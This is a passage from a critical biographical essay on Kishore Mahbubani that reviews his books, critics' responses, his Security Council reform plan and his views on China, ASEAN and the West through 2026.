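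Mahbubani believed that events had proved him right about the dangers of sudden democracy, and he usually cited Yugoslavia. But democracy did not bring Slobodan Milošević to power. He had risen through the Serbian communist party and was already Serbia's president when it held its first multi-party elections in 1990. Taiwan and South Korea are better evidence, but they show only that a country can become rich before it becomes free, not that it has to happen in that order.

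When Western commentators blamed the 1997 crisis on Asian values, Mahbubani answered in the title essay that the damage was not clearly related to political systems. South Korea and Thailand, which the West had praised for democratising, were among the worst hit, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore escaped lightly under three very different systems. This was a good reply, but he then argued that "good governance" protected countries, which he defined as a government's willingness and ability to build resilient systems. By this definition, any country that came through the crisis well had been well governed, so no outcome could have disproved his explanation.

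### The exchange with Ian Buruma

Ian Buruma, a Dutch writer on Asia, reviewed *Can Asians Think?* together with Lee's memoirs in The New York Review of Books in June 1999. He wrote that PAP rule had left most Singaporeans "too frightened to think" and that the government treated them like backward children.

Mahbubani, by then again ambassador to the UN, replied in a letter that September. He argued that a population of sheep could not have built the world's busiest port and fourth-largest financial centre. He compared Singapore to an aircraft in a steep climb, whose passengers had accepted the "fasten seat belts" sign and could loosen their belts as it reached cruising height. He also pointed out that 5,500 foreign publications circulated in this supposedly closed society.

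Buruma answered that he had never denied the economic achievement. He asked how Singapore's spokesmen could represent Asian values or a "non-Western worldview" if Singapore was as different as Mahbubani insisted. Recent events in the Philippines, Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Indonesia suggested to him that most Asians did not want a system in which they could do business but not criticise the government. Singaporeans might be an exception, but he wanted to hear that from citizens in a free press, not from "an official government scribe".

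Buruma asked a good question about representation. Mahbubani had been more careful in 1993, when he said that Asia had no unified view of human rights and that he did not speak for Asia. Carnegie Council's *Thinking About Human Rights and Asian Values* (1996) makes a point similar to Buruma's, that the dispute was mainly among Asians. The "scribe" remark was less fair, since an official can be right. Still, Singapore's government had circulated the 1993 speech at the UN, with a note that it did not necessarily reflect official views.

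Mahbubani's seat-belt comparison was also a prediction, and it did not quickly come true in Singapore. In 2000 the country was already richer per head than Italy or Spain, but the American monitoring group Freedom House still put its press in the lowest category, as Salon noted.

### Asia's rise and the West's privileges

Mahbubani wrote *Beyond the Age of Innocence* (2005) mainly for Americans. He argued that the United States had done more good for the world than any earlier great power, through the order it built after 1945 and the hope it gave to poor people elsewhere, but was losing the world's trust. After the Cold War it had dropped allies it no longer needed and paid little attention to how its decisions affected other countries. The wars and detentions that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made resentment worse, especially among Muslims. He wanted Americans to use their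 power to strengthen international institutions while they still had so much of it.

*The New Asian Hemisphere* (2008) extended the argument from the United States to the whole West. In the book's introduction, which appears in KCLU's *Excerpt* (2008), Mahbubani defines the West as America, Europe, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. He argues that they usually act together on global questions. He predicts that Asia's rise will change the world as much as the West's did, and says that Asians want "to replicate, not dominate, the West".

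He thought Asia was rising because its societies had finally adopted practices that first made the West successful. As Curled Up With Good Book's *The New Asian Hemisphere* reports, the book lists "seven pillars of Western wisdom":

- free markets
- science and technology
- meritocracy, or choosing people for their ability
- pragmatism
- a culture of peace
- the rule of law
- education

In Carnegie Council's *The New Asian Hemisphere* (2008), a talk about the book, he explained how some of these worked. Before China's reforms, a Beijing barber spent an hour on his haircut because he earned the same for five haircuts as for twenty. Markets gave people like him a reason to work faster. Mahbubani emphasized meritocracy most and illustrated it with Brazil, which looks for footballers in its slums but not for economic talent. Asia, he said, had begun to use hundreds of millions of brains that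 it used to waste. His example was Narendra Jadhav, who was born an "untouchable", at the bottom of India's caste system, and became chief economist of the country's central bank.

He argued that Japan's success inspired South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, that their success persuaded China to reform, and that China's growth spurred India. He expected this "March to Modernity" to continue through Pakistan to Iran. This has been his least successful forecast. Pakistan has since gone back to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for several rescue loans, and sanctions have held back Iran's economy for years.

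The other half of the book is about the West's refusal to share power. By convention, a European runs the IMF and an American runs the World Bank, so no Asian could lead either, although Asia had the fastest-growing economies and about $3 trillion in reserves. Mahbubani complained that no leading Western voice had questioned this when the IMF job fell vacant in 2007. He also accused Western governments of becoming incompetent, citing Iraq, stalled trade talks, global warming and nuclear proliferation. Both institutions have changed leaders several times since 2008 and kept to the convention, so his complaint about them has held up well.

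In *The New Asian Hemisphere*, a review in an American military journal, the US Air Force colonel Rizwan Ali found the book's main argument persuasive and recommended the passages that would make Americans most uncomfortable. He credited Mahbubani with an Asian perspective that most other writers on the subject lacked.

The international relations scholar Nick Bisley, in *A remarkably plastic moment*, agreed that the West had to accept a smaller role, but thought Mahbubani exaggerated Western unity and hypocrisy. He cited Britain's intervention in Sierra Leone as an unselfish act and the American military presence in Asia as a benefit to others. He also found Mahbubani "relentlessly optimistic" and too quiet about Asia's growing arsenals. This last criticism matters most, because a culture of peace was one of the seven pillars Mahbubani said Asia had adopted, and by Bisley's account Asia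 was spending more on defence than ever.

### One boat with 193 cabins

Mahbubani had been citing the West's small share of the world's population since the early 1990s. In *The Dangers of Decadence*, his 1993 reply to the political scientist Samuel Huntington's essay on a clash of civilisations, he pointed out that no Western country would let 15 per cent of its people make laws for the other 85 per cent. *The Great Convergence* (2013) put "the West" at 12 per cent of the world's population and "the Rest" at 88 per cent.

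In the book's central image, countries used to be separate boats, which needed only rules to keep them from colliding. Now they are 193 cabins on one boat, one for each UN member. Every cabin has its own captain and crew, but nobody steers the boat, so countries cannot respond properly to shared dangers such as climate change and financial crises.

Mahbubani thought the world's people were becoming more alike. At a Carnegie Endowment launch event, *The Great Convergence* (2013), he cited falling poverty, an Asian middle class that would more than triple in seven years, closer connections between countries and a negligible risk of war between great powers. In The National Interest's interview *The Rise of Global Civilization*, the interviewer asked why the 88 per cent of people living outside the West would treat it gently after centuries of Western dominance. Mahbubani replied that he appealed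 only to self-interest. He said the rest of the world had much to gain from Western universities and research, and that the United States should strengthen international law while it was still the strongest country, because China would use every loophole the United States left.

His plan for the Security Council was the most concrete proposal in the book. His "7-7-7" formula would enlarge the Council from fifteen members to 21:

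- **Seven permanent members with a veto.** China, Russia and the United States would stay, the European Union (EU) would replace Britain and France, and Brazil, India and Nigeria would join.
- **Seven members from a list of 28 middle powers.** The list ranks countries by population and economic output and runs from Japan to Kenya. The General Assembly would elect seven of them for two years at a time, without a veto.
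- **Seven members from the remaining states.** The General Assembly would choose these too, also without a veto.

If the middle powers took equal turns, each would serve for two years in every eight. Small states would have seven seats to themselves instead of competing with larger countries for ten, as they do now. In 2013 Argentina, Australia, Pakistan and South Korea held four of the ten, so small states would have gained about one seat. They would have gained more from not having to campaign against much richer rivals.

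The plan has two serious weaknesses. An amendment to the UN Charter must be ratified by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent ones, so Britain and France would have to agree to give up their own seats. The plan would also increase the number of vetoes from five to seven, making deadlock more likely. Britain has since left the EU, so an EU seat would no longer represent it.

Mahbubani also made a more modest suggestion in the book, that the General Assembly should meet automatically whenever a permanent member vetoed a resolution. The Assembly adopted such a rule in 2022, on a proposal led by Liechtenstein.

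### Donald Emmerson's objections

Donald Emmerson, who headed the Southeast Asia programme at Stanford University, wrote the most detailed criticism of the book. In *Kishore's World*, Emmerson (2013) considered the Security Council plan the book's most constructive part, though unrealistic. He noted that Mahbubani blamed Washington for blocking reform and played down the role of China, whose refusal to let Japan have a veto had ended the previous attempt in 2005.

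Emmerson complained that Mahbubani never defined "convergence". It could mean that poor countries were catching up with rich ones, that everyone was adopting the same beliefs, or that the world was moving towards a common government. Mahbubani also sometimes described convergence as still to come, and sometimes as having already made the division between developed and developing countries irrelevant. The objection is fair, because most of his evidence concerned incomes and trade. That evidence supports the claim that living standards were converging, but gives much less support to his larger claim that a new global civilisation was forming.

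Emmerson also objected to dividing the world in two. Mahbubani wanted to close the OECD, which he called a "narrow and self-serving club" under Western control, but its members included Chile, Japan, Mexico, South Korea and Turkey. He accused "the Western mind" of thinking in black and white, which is itself a black-and-white judgement about hundreds of millions of people. In 2002, a member of his New York audience had raised a similar problem by asking where the West ended now that its cities were so mixed. Mahbubani called it "a very tough question" and answered that families in Chinese or Muslim homes discussed the world differently from Western ones. If so, that is a reason to distinguish many points of view, but his split of the world into 12 and 88 per cent allows for only two. The split is more convincing as a complaint about who runs the IMF and the World Bank.

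Emmerson's strongest objection was that the UN General Assembly did not reliably represent the world's people. Mahbubani thought it was the place to find out quickly what all seven billion of them wanted. But Freedom House rated 47 of the UN's 193 members "not free" and another 57 only "partly free", so 104 governments had doubtful authority to speak for their people. Mahbubani wanted democracy between states but showed little interest in whether they were democratic at home. Even if every government were elected, one vote per state would give Nauru, with about 10,000 people, as much say as India. But none of this justifies the present distribution of power. Two of the five countries with a veto, China and Russia, were also rated "not free", and the case for giving India a permanent seat does not depend on trusting the General Assembly.

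Emmerson was less fair about the boat metaphor. He read the missing captain as a call for humanity to submit to one supremely talented ruler, and joked that the LKY School might supply the candidates. But Mahbubani's 2008 book had called for global governance, not global government, as Ali noted, and the 7-7-7 plan would spread power among more countries.

### *The ASEAN Miracle*

Mahbubani had been writing about ASEAN's success since at least 1996, when he published the article "The ASEAN 'Magic'". *The ASEAN Miracle* (2017), which he wrote with the former Singapore diplomat Jeffery Sng, came out for the organisation's fiftieth anniversary. Mahbubani and Sng argue that ASEAN brought peace to one of the world's most diverse and troubled regions and deserves the Nobel Peace Prize. Its ministers and officials meet constantly, avoid criticising one another's domestic affairs and decide by consensus.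 The authors believe this created a lasting habit of peace over the decades. They also give some credit to luck and to the fear of communism that brought the founders together.

There is good evidence that the habit exists. Indonesia was waging Confrontation against Malaysia and Singapore shortly before the three helped found ASEAN in 1967, and they have not fought since. Vietnam joined in 1995, only six years after it withdrew from Cambodia. Malaysia took island disputes with Indonesia and Singapore to the International Court of Justice, and it accepted the result when it lost the main island in the Singapore dispute in 2008.

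It is harder to show that ASEAN was the cause. According to Weigel, Mahbubani acknowledged in his 1994 essay that the American military presence provided the stability in which East Asia grew. The founding members were also getting richer and fighting communist insurgencies at home, so they had strong reasons to avoid wars with their neighbours even without ASEAN. ASEAN probably helped by giving their leaders regular occasions to settle quarrels privately.

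The habit has also failed at times. Thailand and Cambodia fought over land around an ancient temple between 2008 and 2011. In July 2025 they fought again for five days, with artillery and air strikes, and hundreds of thousands of people fled their homes. Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, hosted the talks that produced a ceasefire, but it had help from President Donald Trump, who threatened to hold up trade deals with Thailand and Cambodia. Fighting broke out again that December. ASEAN has had even less success in Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021 and then ignored most of the peace plan it had agreed to with the other members.

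## What has he argued since 2018 about China, the West and his own life?

In the spring of 2018, a few months after he stopped being dean, Mahbubani published *Has the West Lost It?*, a short book on how Western governments should live with less power. He had published three more books by 2024. He told Bhattacharjee (2025) of the Malaysian weekly The Edge that he now counts writing as his third career, after diplomacy and academia.

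### The Asia Research Institute

Mahbubani became a Distinguished Fellow at the university's Asia Research Institute (ARI) as soon as he left the LKY School, according to Coclanis. This was probably in 2019, when his professorship at the school ended. The fellowship is honorary, and he mostly uses it to write. He told Tan that he writes by hand, usually at weekends, at about 1,000 words an hour. He then sends photos of the pages to research assistants at the institute, who type them up.

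His main project there is the Asian Peace Programme, which commissions short papers on how to calm particular disputes. NUS News' *Kishore Mahbubani spearheads Asian Peace Programme* (2020) announced it on 1 July 2020, two weeks after Indian and Chinese soldiers fought hand to hand on their disputed Himalayan border and at least 24 died. Connected to India's *Kishore Mahbubani spearheads Asian Peace Programme* reported that the first paper, by the political scientist Kanti Bajpai, was about China and India. In Times Higher Education's *Singapore institute looks for solutions in Asian conflict hotspots* (2020), Mahbubani said that Asia had been remarkably peaceful for 30 years and could not take this for granted. His description of those years is roughly true of wars between states, but it leaves out long civil wars in Sri Lanka, Afghanistan and Myanmar.

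The programme later formed a partnership with the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that wants Washington to go to war less often. Mahbubani called the programme "a modest effort" in the Quincy Institute's *New Partnership Between U.S. & Singapore Institutes Centers Collaboration*. A free book, *Can Asians Think of Peace?* (2025), collects the programme's essays from July 2020 to December 2024, with an introduction by him. According to the Asia Research Institute, they cover India's borders with Pakistan and China, relations within Southeast Asia, nuclear war and climate change. He launched the book on 22 August 2025 with George Yeo, a former foreign minister, according to NUS News' *The ingredients of peacemaking in geopolitics* (2025). The subject was timely, as India and Pakistan had exchanged missile strikes that May and Thailand and Cambodia had fought in July. It is hard to trace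 any effect of the essays on the governments concerned.

### Advice to a shrinking West

In *Has the West Lost It?*, Mahbubani blames Western leaders for misreading the end of the Cold War. In 1989 the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in "The End of History?" that liberal democracy had no serious rival left as an ideal. Mahbubani thinks the essay did "brain damage" to Western minds by persuading people that the West did not need to adapt, just as China and India were opening their economies. When China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, it brought hundreds of millions of new workers into competition with Western ones. The United States was by then preoccupied with the attacks of 11 September, which he considers less important than China's entry.

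He recommends a policy he calls minimalist, multilateral and Machiavellian. He wants Western countries to intervene less in other societies, especially Muslim ones, and to strengthen the UN and similar bodies, as he had already urged in *The Great Convergence*. By "Machiavellian" he means that they should pursue their own interests with cunning and stop assuming that their power will be enough. But in Project Syndicate's *Kishore Mahbubani Says More…*, a November 2020 interview, he predicted that Joe Biden would not improve the prospects for UN reform, because Washington still believed that weak international institutions served American interests.

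He restated the diagnosis in *The Asian 21st Century* (2022), a collection of essays and articles that is free to download. It appeared in a series edited by Huiyao Wang and Lu Miao of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank. He told Bhattacharjee that the publisher had hoped for 20,000 downloads and got 3.6 million in 160 countries. *About Kishore Mahbubani* puts the figure at over 3 million. These are Mahbubani's own figures, and many people who download a free book never read it, but the numbers suggest a far larger audience than his other books had.

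In the introduction to *The Asian 21st Century*, Mahbubani (2022) claims that no major Western intellectual disagreed with Fukuyama. This is wrong, because Samuel Huntington did. Mahbubani had reason to know this, since he had answered Huntington's essay on the clash of civilisations in 1993.

The introduction also describes the United States as a plutocracy, a society arranged to benefit its richest 10 or 20 per cent. His main evidence is his claim that the incomes of the poorer half of Americans fell between 1980 and 2010, and that this happened in no other developed country. Their earnings before tax roughly stagnated, but after taxes and benefits they had somewhat more to spend. His claim that they gained far less than the rich is better supported.

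The essays praise East Asia's handling of Covid-19. In *The Asian 21st Century*, a review of the book, the Pakistani scholar Waqar points out that Australia and New Zealand, which Mahbubani counts as Western, also did well. The book came out before China abruptly dropped its Covid restrictions in December 2022 and suffered a huge wave of deaths.

Waqar calls the collection "a tremendous work" for its Asian perspective but finds it one-sided. He complains that Mahbubani never defines the "Asian century" and blames Asia's decline after 1820 on the West alone, ignoring political instability and resistance to modern ideas within Asia. He also finds it inconsistent to describe the West as declining while saying it still dominates global institutions. This last objection is weaker, since Mahbubani's complaint is that the institutions have not changed to reflect the shift in power.

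Waqar's best-known example concerns Guantánamo Bay, the American prison in Cuba where the United States held and abused terrorism suspects. He objects that Mahbubani uses it to condemn the whole West as hypocritical about human rights, although Western societies have courts and campaigners that oppose such abuses. Mahbubani has since given a better argument for including Europe. In *The West has become a lonely, narcissistic civilization*, an article for a London festival in September 2026, he notes that European governments helped the CIA to move prisoners secretly to places where they risked torture. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled against Poland, Italy, Romania, Lithuania and Macedonia over their part in this. Both men therefore have a point, since several European governments were complicit and a European court held them responsible.

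In the same article, Mahbubani argues that the West thinks itself the most virtuous civilisation, while the other 88 per cent of humanity sees it as the most violent. He says it has killed more innocent people in unnecessary wars than any other civilisation in recent decades, and cites a Brown University project which estimates that the wars after 11 September killed at least 940,000 people directly by 2023, and 3.6 to 3.8 million more through disease and hunger. But the estimate counts people killed by every side, including in Syria, where the government and its Russian ally did much of the killing. Mahbubani does not compare these figures with those for the Congo war of 1998 to 2003, in which African governments and militias fought and millions of people may have died.

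He compares Libya's income per head of $11,600 in 2010, the year before Western air strikes helped to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, with $6,700 in 2020. Libyans did become much poorer, but the 2020 figure exaggerates the fall because a blockade stopped most of the country's oil exports for much of that year. His stronger argument is that no Western leader faced consequences for these wars. He accepts that the invasion of Afghanistan began legally, but criticises the West for staying 20 years and then handing the country back to the Taliban.

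### *Has China Won?*

*Has China Won?* (2020) is about the rivalry between the United States and China. Mahbubani devotes a chapter to each side's biggest strategic mistake. By 2024 the book had sold about 50,000 copies, according to Tan, and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers had named it one of his three best books of the year.

Mahbubani argues that China made a mistake by losing the support of American business. American companies had long lobbied Washington for good relations with Beijing, but when Donald Trump started a trade war in 2018, few of them defended China. They were tired of having to hand over technology and of local officials who ignored their complaints. Mahbubani also thinks that Chinese officials became arrogant after the Western financial crisis of 2008. In *2029, the Great Asian Renaissance* (2019), he noted that many of Trump's opponents agreed with the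 president about Chinese trade practices.

Mahbubani argues that America's mistake was to begin the contest with China without a comprehensive long-term strategy. He took this idea from Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and told Bhattacharjee that people would have doubted it if he had said it on his own. The book credited Kissinger, who was still alive when it came out and could have objected.

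Mahbubani has repeated the claim ever since, but it has become harder to defend. In 2021 the United States agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines, and in 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips to China and began to subsidise chip factories at home. He could still reply that these measures are meant to slow China down, and that no administration has explained what relationship it wants with a China that keeps growing. In Bloomberg's *China Can No Longer Be Stopped* (2026), he recommends the American diplomat George Kennan's idea that the outcome of the Cold War would depend on the vitality of each society. He therefore thinks Americans should worry less about aircraft carriers and more about the living standards of their poorer half. When his interviewer, Mishal Husain, suggested that Chinese leaders could plan ahead because they faced no elections, he answered that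 the United States had held elections throughout the Cold War and won it.

In the book's most disputed chapter, on whether China is expansionist, Mahbubani argues that it will become more assertive but does not want to conquer other countries, and he stresses that it has not fought a major war since 1979. He also argues that Washington missed a chance in 2015, when Xi Jinping said that China did not intend to militarise the islands it was building in the South China Sea. He says the US Navy responded by increasing its patrols. But China went on to put missiles on several of the islands, and it could have kept Xi's promise whatever the Americans did. Waqar, reviewing the later collection, which includes an essay with the same title as this chapter, says that Mahbubani plays down both Taiwan and China's territorial disputes with its neighbours. This is a serious gap, because a country can avoid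 war for 40 years and still take reefs and fishing grounds from weaker neighbours.

Mahbubani concludes that a major contest between the United States and China is both inevitable and avoidable. It is inevitable because great powers always try to stay on top, but avoidable because he sees no conflict between the two peoples' basic interests in living well and limiting climate change. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer, who debated the book with him in 2020, thinks this leaves out the main problem. In his theory, no authority stands above states to protect them, so each great power tries to dominate its own region and to stop others from dominating theirs. China would therefore try to push the United States out of Asia even if both peoples wanted to get on with their lives.

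Mahbubani accepts much of this. He told Bloomberg that geopolitics is "a zero-sum game, sadly", and that the desire to be number one is deeply ingrained in the human brain. But he thinks leaders can be persuaded to give it up, or at least to avoid its worst consequences. He told Bhattacharjee that the two countries will probably avoid war unless Taiwan declares independence, in which case China has said it would fight. His case for avoiding conflict therefore depends a good deal on Taiwanese restraint. In the 2019 essay he advised Taiwan to protect its autonomy by building trust with Beijing, and doubted that Taiwan's elected government would behave as rationally as North Korea's.

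Mahbubani also predicted in that essay that Asian countries would refuse to choose between the two powers. Sixteen of them, from Japan to Bangladesh, traded more with China than with the United States in 2016, although India's trade with each was almost equal. "China will be around for the next thousand years", he wrote, so its neighbours would be unwise to alienate it. Most ASEAN governments have avoided taking sides. He also expected Australia, Japan and the Philippines to hesitate, but these more anxious neighbours have since moved closer to Washington despite their trade with China. Australia has signed up for the submarines, Japan has sharply raised its defence spending and the Philippines has opened more bases to American troops.

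Mahbubani has become more hopeful about Trump during his second term. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Mahbubani (2026) suggested in *What will be the main long-term impact of the Trump-Xi summit?* that historians might remember Trump for persuading the United States to accept China as a great power and for creating "a new G2 world", led by the two countries. He expected the real fight to be between Trump and the rest of Washington. A day later, Bloomberg published the interview in which he said that American policy towards China stayed the same under Trump and Biden because "it's not about personalities". But if Trump can change the relationship as much as Mahbubani hopes, personalities matter more than he claimed in that interview.

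In November, after Xi's state visit to the United States, Mahbubani and Li Li argued in *Can a G-2 order work in a multilateral world?* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the two countries should coordinate and lead on global problems without ruling the world together. A small state has good reason to insist on this, because two great powers that get on well can also settle matters without consulting it. Mahbubani saw this happen over Cambodia. He told Bloomberg that in 1981 the United States sided with China against ASEAN on whether Pol Pot's forces could return to power after a Vietnamese withdrawal, because it needed China against the Soviet Union.

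### Europe's interests

Mahbubani is even less patient with Europe than with the United States. He told Bhattacharjee that the European Union's economy had once been ten times the size of China's, was now about the same size and would be half as large by 2050. He also said that Kissinger had privately shared his low opinion of recent European leaders.

In the 2019 essay, he wrote that Europe's main long-term danger was mass migration from neighbouring Africa, whose population might be ten times Europe's by 2100. He argued that Chinese investment would create jobs in Africa and keep people at home, so Europe was harming itself by following Washington in opposing it. One weakness in this argument is that emigration from very poor countries often rises at first as they develop, because more people can afford to leave.

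Three years later Russia invaded Ukraine, and most European governments concluded that Russia was their main threat. Mahbubani kept to his earlier advice. In "It's Time for Europe to Do the Unthinkable", published in Foreign Policy magazine in early 2025, he urged Europeans to show they were willing to leave NATO, and to seek a grand bargain with Russia and a new understanding with China. Trump was then negotiating with Russia without them, so Mahbubani had good grounds for saying that loyalty to the United States had brought them little.

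The bargain with Russia is the hardest part to reconcile with his career. Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine, and any deal that accepted this would reward a large country for invading a smaller one. He had spent his first term at the UN gathering votes against Vietnam so that it would not be rewarded for invading Cambodia. He thinks Western leaders were right to be outraged by the killing of Ukrainian civilians, but also that Western actions helped provoke the invasion.

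### The memoir

*Living the Asian Century* (2024) is Mahbubani's tenth book and the first about himself. Coclanis reads it as a motivational story for younger Asians. Mahbubani wants them to believe that they can rise from poverty as he did. He opens the first chapter by blaming the British for the partition that uprooted his parents. But he goes on, as the Asian Review of Books notes, to credit the state with much of his good fortune, from school meals to public libraries, though his sisters did not get the same chances.

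The book gives an insider's view of Singapore's three best-known founding leaders and their disagreements. Coclanis finds the pages on Goh Keng Swee especially rich. Mahbubani presents all three as rebels against a colonial power. As a rebellious student he could see himself in them, but they also taught him to be hard-headed about power. His stories about Lee Kuan Yew are less comfortable, since in several Lee rebukes or rejects him. He told Bhattacharjee that his student articles criticising Lee had helped his career because they made Lee notice him.

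In *Undiplomatically speaking*, a review in the Southeast Asian magazine Mekong Review, Neo jokes that the swipe at the British justifies the subtitle, "An Undiplomatic Memoir", by the first page. Coclanis disagrees. He finds Mahbubani "generally discreet" about other people, with few scores settled. Mahbubani is much franker about himself, including the collapse of his first marriage and his worry that the divorce would hurt his chances of promotion.

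Both reviewers who wrote at length regretted what he left out. Coclanis wanted more about his political and economic ideas and his other nine books. The reviewer in the Asian Review of Books found surprisingly little about why contemporary China interests him so much, and thought he said too little about his retirement in 2017 and his quarrel with Singapore's foreign policy establishment. The same reviewer wanted him to reflect on being a public intellectual in Singapore after its leaders have censured him. Readers most needed him to explain these parts of his life, because the other accounts come from his critics or from brief official statements. Mahbubani declined to comment when Tan asked about Huang Jing's expulsion.

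### Is he too sympathetic to China?

Tan reports that *Has China Won?* confirmed Mahbubani's reputation among detractors as an apologist for China. He told her this was the "biggest misunderstanding" of his work. He said loud English-speaking Western voices dominate the debate, most Chinese do not argue well in English, and he has to be aggressive to be heard. In Singapore, where people do not see the Westerners he is arguing with, he only looks pro-China. He also said he was defending Singapore's interests, because a trading nation would suffer if the United States tried harder to bring China down.

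Some of what he says about China supports him. He told Bloomberg that "benevolent great power is an oxymoron" and compared China's neighbours to someone sitting next to a cat that has suddenly turned into a tiger. He said they have to adjust without kowtowing, and that they tell Beijing their worries in private because public insults do not work in Asia. He told Singapore something similar in the Qatar article. Because such talks are private, outsiders cannot easily check how frank he is with the Chinese.

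His answers about repression are much less convincing. Husain asked him about Xinjiang, the western region where China detained Muslims in re-education camps. Mahbubani replied that the West does not generally like Muslims, uses the subject to embarrass China and has done nothing about Gaza. The complaint about double standards has some support outside the West. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating Xinjiang, with Indonesia, Pakistan and Qatar in the majority. But the UN's own human rights office had found that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity, and Western hypocrisy has no bearing on whether that finding was right. In 1993 Mahbubani himself listed torture and disappearances among the things no government may do.

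He also argued that China cannot be a "harsh, dark communist gulag", because more than 130 million Chinese travel abroad each year and then go home. This shows that China lets most of its people travel and that most have something to return to, but it is little evidence about the people China imprisons or refuses a passport. He defended China's peaceful intentions at home and abroad on China Books Review's podcast *Ep. 14* (2024), whose hosts wrote that they "pushed back on all points".

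On 20 November 2026 Mahbubani received one of three Outstanding Achievement Awards at the Orchid Awards in Beijing. The China International Communications Group, a state media and publishing organisation, gives the awards to foreigners for promoting cultural exchange (*Third Orchid Awards honor 10 intl contributors to cultural exchange*, 2026). The other two went to the British film director Malcolm Clarke and to Alyson Annan, who coaches China's women's hockey team (*Orchideenpreise 2026 würdigen zehn internationale Persönlichkeiten*, 2026). Li Shulei, the head of the Communist Party's Publicity Department, gave a speech at the ceremony. Xinhua's *China honors international contributors to cultural exchange* (2026) describes the awards as helping to implement the Global Civilization Initiative, a Chinese government proposal for more exchange between civilisations.

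Mahbubani praised that initiative as "timely and necessary" in Xinhua's *Asia sees "explosion of cultural confidence," says Singaporean scholar Kishore Mahbubani* (2026), an interview he gave before the trip. He said young Westerners should visit China and see for themselves that it was thriving. The award shows that the officials in charge of China's image abroad find his opinions useful. It is not evidence that China bought them, because he had been saying similar things for decades before the award existed.
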